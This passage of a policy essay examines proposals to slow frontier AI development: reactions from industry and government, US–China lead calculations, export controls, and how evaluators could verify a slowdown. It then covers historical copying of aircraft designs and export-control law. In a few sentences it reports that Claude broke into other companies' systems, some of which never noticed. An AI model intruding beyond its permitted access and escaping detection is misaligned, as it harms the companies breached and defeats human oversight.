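Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that invites evaluators in can presumably also ask them to leave. The evaluators could still make it harder for the company to break a promise quietly, but they could not make the company keep it.

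Karpf argues more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that an industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public while Amodei, its chief executive, warned about racing. Anthropic went public on 19 November, but Altman said in September that he would delay OpenAI's public offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. A company with public shareholders will find it harder to give up revenue for safety, which strengthens Karpf's case for making the rules compulsory, though neither company's decision is much evidence about whether slowing down is a good idea.

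The plan protects the American lead by limiting how far anyone slows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Carlsmith calls slowing down in this way burning a lead. Amodei also wants to extend the lead. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had called in July for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful models.

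### The industry agrees, the president does not

Altman replied on the day of the essay that he agreed and that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access, the first step in the call, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call more cautiously, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

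President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he said unnamed "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that a day later Trump called the premise of the slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech, writing on 17 September, adds that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

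Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that China would overtake the United States if there were a moratorium, and that Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, though Johnson's point about regulation does apply to what he asked for. How strong that point is depends on how much a given rule would slow companies down. Requiring them to admit evaluators would delay them far less than requiring them to stop.

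David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the most awkward reply. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes him telling the companies to "go ahead" if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

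Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself. Anthropic's answer, quoted at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), is that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. And if competition law prevents a joint slowdown, the companies need the government's permission to slow down together. Sacks's remark about liability supports the companies more than he seems to intend. If the prospect of lawsuits makes them more careful, their interest aligns with the public's, at least for harms that lead to a lawsuit.

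### A lead that can never be recovered

Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow". On 17 September, Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen gave the reasoning behind such statements in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), relying on Christian Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Thiessen writes that during the Cold War, the United States could always have caught up in missiles by building them faster. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.

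This assumes that the follower has no advantage, such as more chips, better ideas or the chance to copy. Even if Brose is right that a lost lead can never be recovered, China is the country behind, so the United States could slow down by less than its lead, return to full speed and stay in front. Brose's argument is therefore a reason to keep the lead, but not necessarily all of it. It does make misjudging the lead very dangerous. If the United States planned a six-month delay because it thought it was nine months ahead, when it was really three, it could end up permanently behind. A government that took Brose seriously and still wanted to slow down would have to keep a large margin and watch Chinese progress closely.

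### What a Chinese lead would do

Amodei names Bessent and agrees with him about the danger of a Chinese lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that such a lead would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. He adds that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

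Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he says the danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. America might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI working in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, components, engineers and military units that know how to use them. A real strategic advantage would be specific, such as the ability to hack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair.

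He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will obey its government. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese projects lose control and the possibility that they keep it. Amodei's claim about careful American prevention is weaker, because the incident that persuaded him to write happened at an American company, and his own company had found three smaller ones.

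Bauschard also worries that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI cold war and notes that Amodei had just described his own position on China as hawkish. Advocates of pacing who insist on a permanent lead do face this problem, because the lead and the controls that protect it alarm Beijing even if the slower pace reassures it.

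China did not take up the call to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that China was pursuing its own AI governance and that serious global cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident. The *Qiushi* article two months later suggests that the Communist Party at least takes Amodei's first reason seriously.

### How much time the lead could buy

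If the United States may slow only by the length of its lead, that length limits how much the plan can achieve. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Cain reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, independent evaluators placed it third on a leading index of capability, behind two American systems. The gap may be wider than such rankings show, because they exclude unreleased American models. It may also be narrower in military and industrial uses.

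America's lead in computing power is larger. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define a data centre differently and a count doesn't reflect their size. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in computing substantial and argues that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

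How much the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on both the length of that lead and China's speed. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that a dangerous level of capability is twelve months of research away at the present American pace, and that China is either three or six months of research behind. The entries are the number of months the United States could add to those twelve before China reached that level first.

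| China's pace, compared with America's now | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 8 | 12 |
| Half | 18 | 24 |

If the United States has a six-month lead and China develops AI equally fast, China needs eighteen months to reach the dangerous level, so the United States can add six months to its own schedule. If China works at half that speed, it needs thirty-six months and the United States can add twenty-four. Halving China's speed therefore quadruples the time the United States can add. Adding the full amount would use up the entire lead, so a cautious government would add much less.

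Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the United States slows only as much as its lead of some months allows, it cannot gain that much time unless China slows as well. An agreement, less American work to copy, or a shortage of chips could slow China.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

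If each release remained as large an advance as before, Moonshot would be working at half speed, as in the bottom row of the table. The effect on China as a whole may be smaller for several reasons. The rule requires licences and may not cut off access entirely. Moonshot is one company of dozens, and others may depend less on rented foreign chips. A company that waits a year may also put more into each release. Moonshot also has an interest in what Washington believes, but it isn't clear what it would want Washington to believe, because saying that controls hurt could encourage either their repeal or their extension.

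Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill in early December. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei supports three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States is considering pacing, it must get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint too.

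Export controls and an agreement to slow down can work against each other. If Washington offers to slow down together while cutting off more chips, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the aim is to keep China behind. He could also conclude that China will lose the race and should settle for an agreement. His conclusion probably depends on whether the United States would relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. Amodei wants America to seek cooperation "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves it less to offer China.

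### From the state visit to the second essay

Xi Jinping came to the White House in late September, less than two weeks after the president had rejected a slowdown. The visit led to steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, but not to a limit on the speed of AI development. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent, in an interview on 3 October, still described the arrangement as something the United States would propose. Bessent had changed his emphasis since his warning that nothing else would matter, and now said that the laboratories must take responsibility for their own risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

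At home the administration also chose voluntary measures. On 29 September it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with the president. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not the superintelligence of the race argument. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord resembles an industry-wide version of Amodei's first step, and neither requires any company to slow down.

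On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These subjects are easier to agree on than speed, because the United States and China could both accept them without giving up any advantage. A later agreement on speed would also need independent checks.

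In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also rejects the picture of AI as dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds by how they build it. Leahy used a similar picture against Verdon. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

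The speed limit is the most specific of these. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself and delay one training run by six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the delays these measures would cause, using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

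| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to a training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's research would continue in the meantime, so most of the progress that would have gone into the delayed model would arrive anyway. Waiting two weeks to use each new model for research would gain about a month, so the length of a delay can overstate or understate its effect.

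Amodei's 60 to 90 days would set the United States back two to five months, roughly equal to a lead of some months. That fits his rule, but the rule allows only a short slowdown. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

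They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year of careful work is nearly enough, a country can get much of that year from its lead and from chip controls. If alignment takes ten years, only an agreement with China can provide them, and a short American pause is a small sacrifice compared with the chance of getting one. The weakness of Lifland's plan is that the United States would lose some of its lead before China had agreed to anything, and the Soviet response to the American renunciation of biological weapons is a bad precedent. But his pause would end if China kept racing, whereas the United States kept to the biological weapons treaty for years without knowing that the Soviet Union was breaking it.

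### What inspectors would have to check

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt that a slowdown could be policed by limiting the computing power used to train models, even though chips and electricity are hard to hide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, posted on 4 December, he wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that number as its threshold for reporting large models. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in existence.

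Faster progress in algorithms also gives an honest country less time to discover cheating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present performance in about fifteen months, compared with a little over two years under the older estimate that Carlsmith used.

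Kaplan's title suggests measuring what a model can do instead. A government could then require more safety work once a model passes a certain level, whatever it took to train. But somebody has to decide which tests count and whether a safeguard is good enough, and Lifland expects endless arguments about these judgements because the science of assessing risk is still poor. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan's objection is weaker against this cap than against a limit on training, because researchers need computing power to try out new algorithms. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

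To check a cap on research, inspectors would have to know what the chips are being used for. The same chips can process customers' queries and run experiments at different times, and a data centre's electricity use is much the same for both. Someone would have to read the records of which jobs ran where and check that they were complete. Embedded evaluators could do this at an American company if it gave them the same access as employees.

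A waiting period needs even closer inspection, because breaking it leaves no trace outside the company. The evaluators would have to confirm that researchers were not using the new model. They would also need a definition of "significantly greater" capability that a company could not evade through many small improvements. Lifland's estimate assumes no such loophole exists.

The difficulty in China is access. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, which gives the United States a fair idea of what those companies have finished, but not of what they are holding back or how they do their research. To show how the research is done, Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its companies' offices and data centres, and Washington would have to let China check American ones without giving away the secrets behind its lead. METR's work at Anthropic met a similar problem on a small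 scale. Although Anthropic had chosen the evaluator, it withheld most of the best evidence from publication because that evidence might help others go faster.

The hotline requires none of this, which is why the two governments could discuss it so soon. It relies on each country to report its own accidents. Two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins, and would not have known if Anthropic had not told them. A government that learned of a similar accident at one of its own laboratories would have to decide whether to tell its main rival that it had lost control of a powerful system.

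## Jet engines and fighter designs that reached rival states

Anthropic's redactions are based on the assumption that rivals can go faster by reading others' work. That assumption is easier to check with aircraft. Since 1944 foreign states have bought, confiscated, licensed and stolen British and American designs, and much of what they then built is on public record.

### The Nene engine

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union unexpectedly ordered 20 Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent jet engines from Britain. Soviet factories were copying German wartime jet engines, which wore out quickly. Britain was in debt and wanted Soviet timber. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin warned that the Soviets might be producing copies within three to five years, and burst out at one meeting, "How mad we are!" Prime Minister Clement Attlee approved the sale anyway.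 By the summer of 1947 more than 50 engines had reached Soviet ports.

The Air Ministry had reassured Attlee that Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and would stay several steps ahead of any customer. A company that publishes last year's AI model but keeps this year's private is similarly betting that it can stay ahead of those who use the older one.

The Soviets moved faster than Bevin had estimated. Eighteen months after the first shipment, Soviet technicians had put copies of the Nene into the first MiG-15 fighters. By 1950 the Soviet Union had hundreds of MiG-15s and was building more than 200 a month. Over Korea the MiG was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the newer F-86 could match it. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviets had improved the Nene until it was "superior to any jet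 engine we have today". American F-86 pilots still shot down more aircraft than they lost, perhaps because they were better trained. Rolls-Royce may well have been several steps ahead in its workshops, but that lead did not help pilots who had to fight MiGs in older planes.

The Soviets could see how British factories made jet engines, as well as the finished engines. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, an enthusiasts' history, records that a Soviet delegation spent most of December 1946 visiting British aircraft and engine factories. The delegation included a metallurgist and the engine designer Vladimir Klimov, who stayed until February.

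Smithsonian magazine concludes that the MiG would have had no realistic chance of controlling the air over Korea without a British engine. It is less certain how long the Soviets would have needed to develop their own, but a later dispute gives some idea. In the early 1950s Britain wanted to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, whose newer version used Rolls-Royce's more advanced Avon engine. Washington objected that Soviet agents would get hold of an Avon. Britain offered safeguards, such as keeping spare engines abroad in buildings that the British owned and supervised, but the Americans thought them too weak. One American negotiator admitted privately that his side was under pressure from its own aircraft industry, which had no jet airliner to sell.

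Then several Comets broke up in flight, and Britain grounded them all in 1954. On May Day that year, large new Soviet jets flew over Moscow with engines of the same general type as the Avon, but apparently more powerful. Soviet engineers had not needed an Avon to build them, so keeping the Avon secret would have delayed them little. Refusing to sell the Nene might have delayed them by a few years, a period that included the Korean War.

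### Copying a whole bomber

The Tu-4 was a larger job because the Soviets set out to copy an entire aircraft. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings at Vladivostok after missions against the Japanese. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years.

Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* reports that Tupolev's engineers dismantled one bomber, kept another as a reference and flew the third. A thousand draftsmen helped turn about 105,000 parts into 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev drew on 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes, and any manager who missed a deadline had to explain himself to Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police.

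A popular story holds that the Soviets copied the B-29 slavishly, down to a repair patch on the fuselage. They did copy the patch, mainly so that nobody could accuse them of disobeying Stalin. They changed many of the parts that mattered more:

| Part | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium skin | 1/16 inch (1.59 mm) | 0.8 to 1.8 mm, in metric sizes |
| Engines | Wright, 2,200 horsepower | Shvetsov, 2,300 horsepower |
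| Guns | .50-calibre machine guns | 23 mm cannon |
| Remote control of the guns | Analogue computers | Copied |
| Tyres | American | Bought abroad as war surplus |

Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29's skin by measurement alone, because Soviet mills could not roll sheet to a sixteenth of an inch. They had to work out how much strength each part needed and choose a thicker or thinner sheet. They did this so well that the Tu-4 weighed only 1 per cent more than the B-29. They already had a suitable substitute for the engine because Soviet factories had built Wright engines under licence for years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

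The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, just under 23 months after the order. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the US Army's order for prototypes to the B-29's first flight. The Soviets started from much further behind, and their first Tu-4 was a production aircraft rather than a prototype like Boeing's first B-29. Even so, having complete aircraft to take apart saved them less time than one might expect, and mostly spared them the risk of building a bomber that didn't work.

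Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, failing propellers and faulty landing gear, and the type became truly operational only in 1948 and 1949. The fleet eventually reached 845 aircraft, which could have attacked New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. The Tu-4 was soon obsolete, as the Soviets could see in Korea, where MiG-15s were shooting down the American bomber it was copied from. The project's lasting benefit was that thousands of workers learned new skills and factories became able to make electronics and materials they could not make before. But Stalin had cancelled Tupolev's own bomber to make room for the copy, and Tupolev believed his would have been better.

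### What Japan needed besides the F-16's drawings

The manufacturer of the F-16, the plane whose blueprints Leahy asked Verdon about, helped others copy it, unlike the owners of the Nene and the B-29. Belgium, the Netherlands, Turkey and South Korea have assembled F-16s under licence. According to *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, such agreements gave the allies data on production, maintenance and operation. They did not include the design data an ally would need to alter the plane safely.

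In November 1988 Japan agreed with the United States to develop a new fighter from the F-16, with a wing 25 per cent larger and a longer fuselage. It was first called the FS-X and later the F-2. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that the US Air Force released more than 90 per cent of the documents it reviewed, some in modified form. Mitsubishi, the main Japanese contractor, asked the Air Force to reconsider about 250 documents it had refused to release, and the Air Force refused about 200 of them again.

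Mitsubishi still needed help after it received the data package. It asked Lockheed, which by then made the F-16, to clarify or complete the data and to replace pages that were missing or illegible. Lockheed also had to pass on later changes to the design. By March 1994 the State Department had issued at least 518 export licences for the project. Japan bought the prototypes' engines from General Electric, and more than 200 American companies won contracts. Mitsubishi needed this support even though it was one of the most capable manufacturers in the world and the F-16 had been in service for over a decade. Someone who simply downloaded the same documents would have nobody to ask about missing or unclear pages.

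The United States also let Japanese companies make some parts without sharing how they had been developed. It licensed 22 items, including the windshield and landing gear, on a "build-to-print" basis. The companies got the drawings and specifications needed to replicate each item, but no detailed design or development data. A company with only this information can make good landing gear but cannot easily tell how much lighter a strut could be, because the drawing shows the strut's dimensions without the calculations and failed tests behind them.

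The most important technology Washington withheld was the flight-control software. The F-16 is deliberately unstable to make it agile, so a computer must constantly adjust its control surfaces to keep it in the air. Japan could have the software only if Lockheed developed it in America with minimal Japanese participation, so Japan chose to write its own. American officials thought writing it was the only serious technical obstacle to the prototype's first flight. The prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than first planned, though a political review in Washington and a deadlock over contracts also contributed to the delay.

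Japan's estimate of the development cost had meanwhile risen by 70 per cent, from 165 billion to 280 billion yen. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) gives the plan at that point as 130 aircraft at about $80 million each, and Japan eventually built fewer than 100. Buying F-16s would have cost far less, but Japan paid the difference partly to gain experience. Its engineers learned to make an aircraft's systems work together, and they gained a skill by writing the software that they would not have gained by receiving it. They did not learn to make the most advanced parts of the engine, which the United States refused to license even when it let a Japanese company build most of the rest.

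### Stolen files and the aircraft that followed

A rival that steals documents still lacks people to explain them. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, partly filled that role. He admitted conspiring from October 2008 to March 2014 with two people in China who broke into the networks of American defence companies. American prosecutors identified the two as Chinese military officers. One of them sent Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su told him which to take. A California court sentenced Su to 46 months in prison in July 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

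How much the hackers took is uncertain. Segal, in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking*, puts it at about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 military transport, including detailed drawings, measurements and flight-test data, as well as material on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Prosecutors cited one hacker's claim to have taken 85,000 C-17 files. Both figures may be inflated, since Segal notes that the hackers sounded like freelancers marketing themselves. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the C-17 data was classified.

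Su's expertise may have been as useful to the hackers as their access. He marked 146 files and folders in a 1,467-page file list, showed stolen C-17 documents to Chinese experts, and translated a plan for testing the F-35 in flight. Skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours on that plan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 30 years of one person's work. The plan specified the tests, the number of aircraft and the instruments. Anyone who stole it could avoid planning useless tests, but would still have to build and fly the aircraft.

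AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) quotes Su as writing that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels", but he hoped to sell the data and so had a reason to exaggerate. The clearest suspected result is the Y-20, a transport plane built in Xi'an that looks much like the C-17. Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) names the Y-20's maker as a company under suspicion, and AIN reports that people credit the stolen data with making the plane possible.

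The dates make the stronger claim doubtful. The hackers took the C-17 files in about 2010, and the Y-20 first flew in January 2013. Three years is a short time to design a large transport from scratch, so the Y-20's makers had probably settled the main layout before they saw the files. The data could still have helped them with details and testing. It did not give them an engine, and the first Y-20s flew with Russian ones.

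Resemblance is weak evidence of copying. A Chinese fighter that became the J-35 looks much like the F-35, but designers who want a plane to reflect little radar tend to choose similar shapes. Proving what the thefts contributed would require Chinese design records that nobody outside China has seen.

### Are modern aircraft harder to copy?

The Soviets copied the Nene in eighteen months, but China had much more trouble with a later engine. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) recounts reports that China's WS-10 fighter engine may have started from the CFM56, an airliner engine that China bought from the United States in the 1980s. Decades after that purchase, early versions of the WS-10 still fell well short of the Russian engine they were meant to match.

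The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that a rising state can no longer catch up as cheaply by using research that the leader has paid for. Many scholars had assumed that states could catch up this way, and Gilli and Gilli accept that this was roughly true in the early twentieth century. A complex weapon has more parts that can interfere with one another. Going from 100 components to 1,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, about a hundredfold. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the problem, and the F-35 has about 5.6 million lines of it.

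To copy such a weapon, a state needs its own laboratories, test facilities, specialized suppliers and experienced engineers, which are most of what it would need to invent one. Much of the knowledge also lies in how teams work together, which a hacker cannot download. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) adds that a country needs long and expensive trial and error before it can build the most advanced weapons.

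Turbine blades in a modern fighter engine sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with fine internal channels for cooling air. Someone with a captured blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but would still have to work out how to cast thousands of them without flaws. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*, written after China unveiled its J-20 stealth fighter, quotes the naval scholar Andrew Erickson calling these metallurgical skills a "bottleneck".

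The Gillis write in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that is the chance per flight, an air force with 100 such fighters that each fly 200 times a year would have about 20 engine failures a year. With two engines that fail independently, the chance of losing both on a flight is one in a million, or one such flight in 50 years for the same fleet. A country with mediocre engines can therefore still field a twin-engine fighter such as the J-20, but not a copy of the single-engine F-16.

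The Gillis test their theory by comparing two imitators. Britain completed the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, with Russian engines. Both cases fit the theory, but two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Differences between the imitators may have mattered as much as differences between the weapons, since Imperial Germany was already one of the strongest industrial powers when it began building its ship, while China in 2005 was still building up its aircraft industry.

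China's engines and fighters have improved considerably since the Gillis wrote. It now fits the WS-10 to the J-20 and the single-engine J-10C, so its air force must have come to trust the engine. In May 2025 Pakistan used J-10Cs against India, and American officials said the jets had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. That September, China's navy showed a J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. In December 2024, two new tailless aircraft had appeared over Chinese cities, three months before the United States chose a company to build its next fighter.

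None of this shows how long Chinese engines last between overhauls or how well the J-20 avoids radar detection. The outcome of an air battle also depends on missiles, radar and training. The J-20 also flew for years without the more powerful WS-15 engine its designers wanted. But as of 2026, these aircraft make it hard to argue that complexity keeps a determined rival permanently behind.

The Gillis' narrower claim, that copying has become slow and expensive, has held up better than the hope some readers took from it. Foreign help also contributed to China's progress. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's capabilities, but lists the difficulty of copying among the strategy's limits. Foreign designs seem to have helped China most where it also spent decades developing its own factories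 and engineers.

### Who could use a published fighter design

If someone posted the complete plans of the F-16, China would have little reason to build one, since it already makes a comparable fighter. Its engineers would study the plans for ideas and for mistakes to avoid, as Su's customers could with the F-35 test plan. They might gain more from learning how to defeat the plane, because drawings can reveal where a structure is weakest or which parts reflect the most radar. Secrecy protects against that use even when a rival can't build a copy or doesn't want to. China would learn more about both designing and defeating fighters from the plans of a newer one, such as the F-35. Materials and testing would still limit it, but it has the laboratories and test ranges to work on them.

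A middling industrial power whose factories make airframes but not fighter engines would get stuck sooner. Given time, it could probably produce much of the fuselage, but it would need presses large enough to forge structural parts and milling machines that cut them to within hundredths of a millimetre, and states restrict the export of many such machines. It would also have to buy the engine from another country, as Japan did. A government that can block engine sales therefore keeps a good deal of control over who flies the plane, even if rivals get the drawings.

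A poor state without an aircraft industry could not build the plane, but it might use the plans to maintain planes it already owned. Iran bought American F-14s before its 1979 revolution and has since had to keep them flying without the manufacturer's support. A government in that position would value drawings of a part that wears out, such as a hydraulic pump, far more than drawings of a wing. Published plans would weaken a US embargo on spare parts, although the government would still have to test each part before using it in flight.

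A small group that obtained these designs could build almost nothing from them. It would have no way to cast the turbine blades, no wind tunnel or engine test stand, and no experienced engineers to spot a slightly flawed part before it failed in flight. An AI model might one day supply some of that experience, but the group would still need the metal, the machines and a runway.

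## Court fights over a hydrogen bomb article, encryption code and gun files

An American who posted the plans of an F-16 online would probably be breaking the law, even though a small group could build almost nothing from them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treat revealing a weapon's design to foreigners as exporting it, and foreigners can read a public web page. US officials have used secrecy and export laws to try to stop people from publishing a hydrogen bomb article, encryption software, and files for 3D-printed guns. All three are now public, but the results have been very different.

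### Why an F-16 design is technical data

*§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines technical data as information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article. It includes blueprints, drawings, photographs and instructions. Defence articles are the items on the US Munitions List, whose aircraft category, also in the eCFR, covers fighters and the technical data directly related to them. The F-16's plans therefore count as technical data even if they are unclassified.

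The list covers parts specially designed for the newest aircraft, such as the F-22 and F-35, but not parts that the F-35 shares with the F-16. Many ordinary F-16 parts and their drawings come under the Commerce Department's looser export rules instead.

The definition of technical data excludes general principles taught in schools and universities, which is why aeronautics textbooks are legal. It also excludes information in the public domain, which the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* defines as information that is already published and generally accessible, for example in books, in patents or on unrestricted websites.

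The State Department, which runs ITAR, has long held that people need permission to put technical data into the public domain, so they can't free plans from control just by posting them. In 2019 the United States had a Russian video-game developer extradited from Georgia for obtaining F-16 manuals through eBay, where Americans had been openly selling them. Commerce's rules are more generous, and under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting unclassified software or technology on a public website is normally enough to free it from control. The exceptions are some encryption software and some gun files, and both exist because of the disputes described below.

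### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland believed that secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons but did not stop others from getting them. Without a security clearance, he worked out how a fission bomb sets off the fusion fuel by reading encyclopaedias and other public sources, visiting weapons plants and questioning people who worked in the field.

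According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That law restricts information about nuclear weapon design until the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

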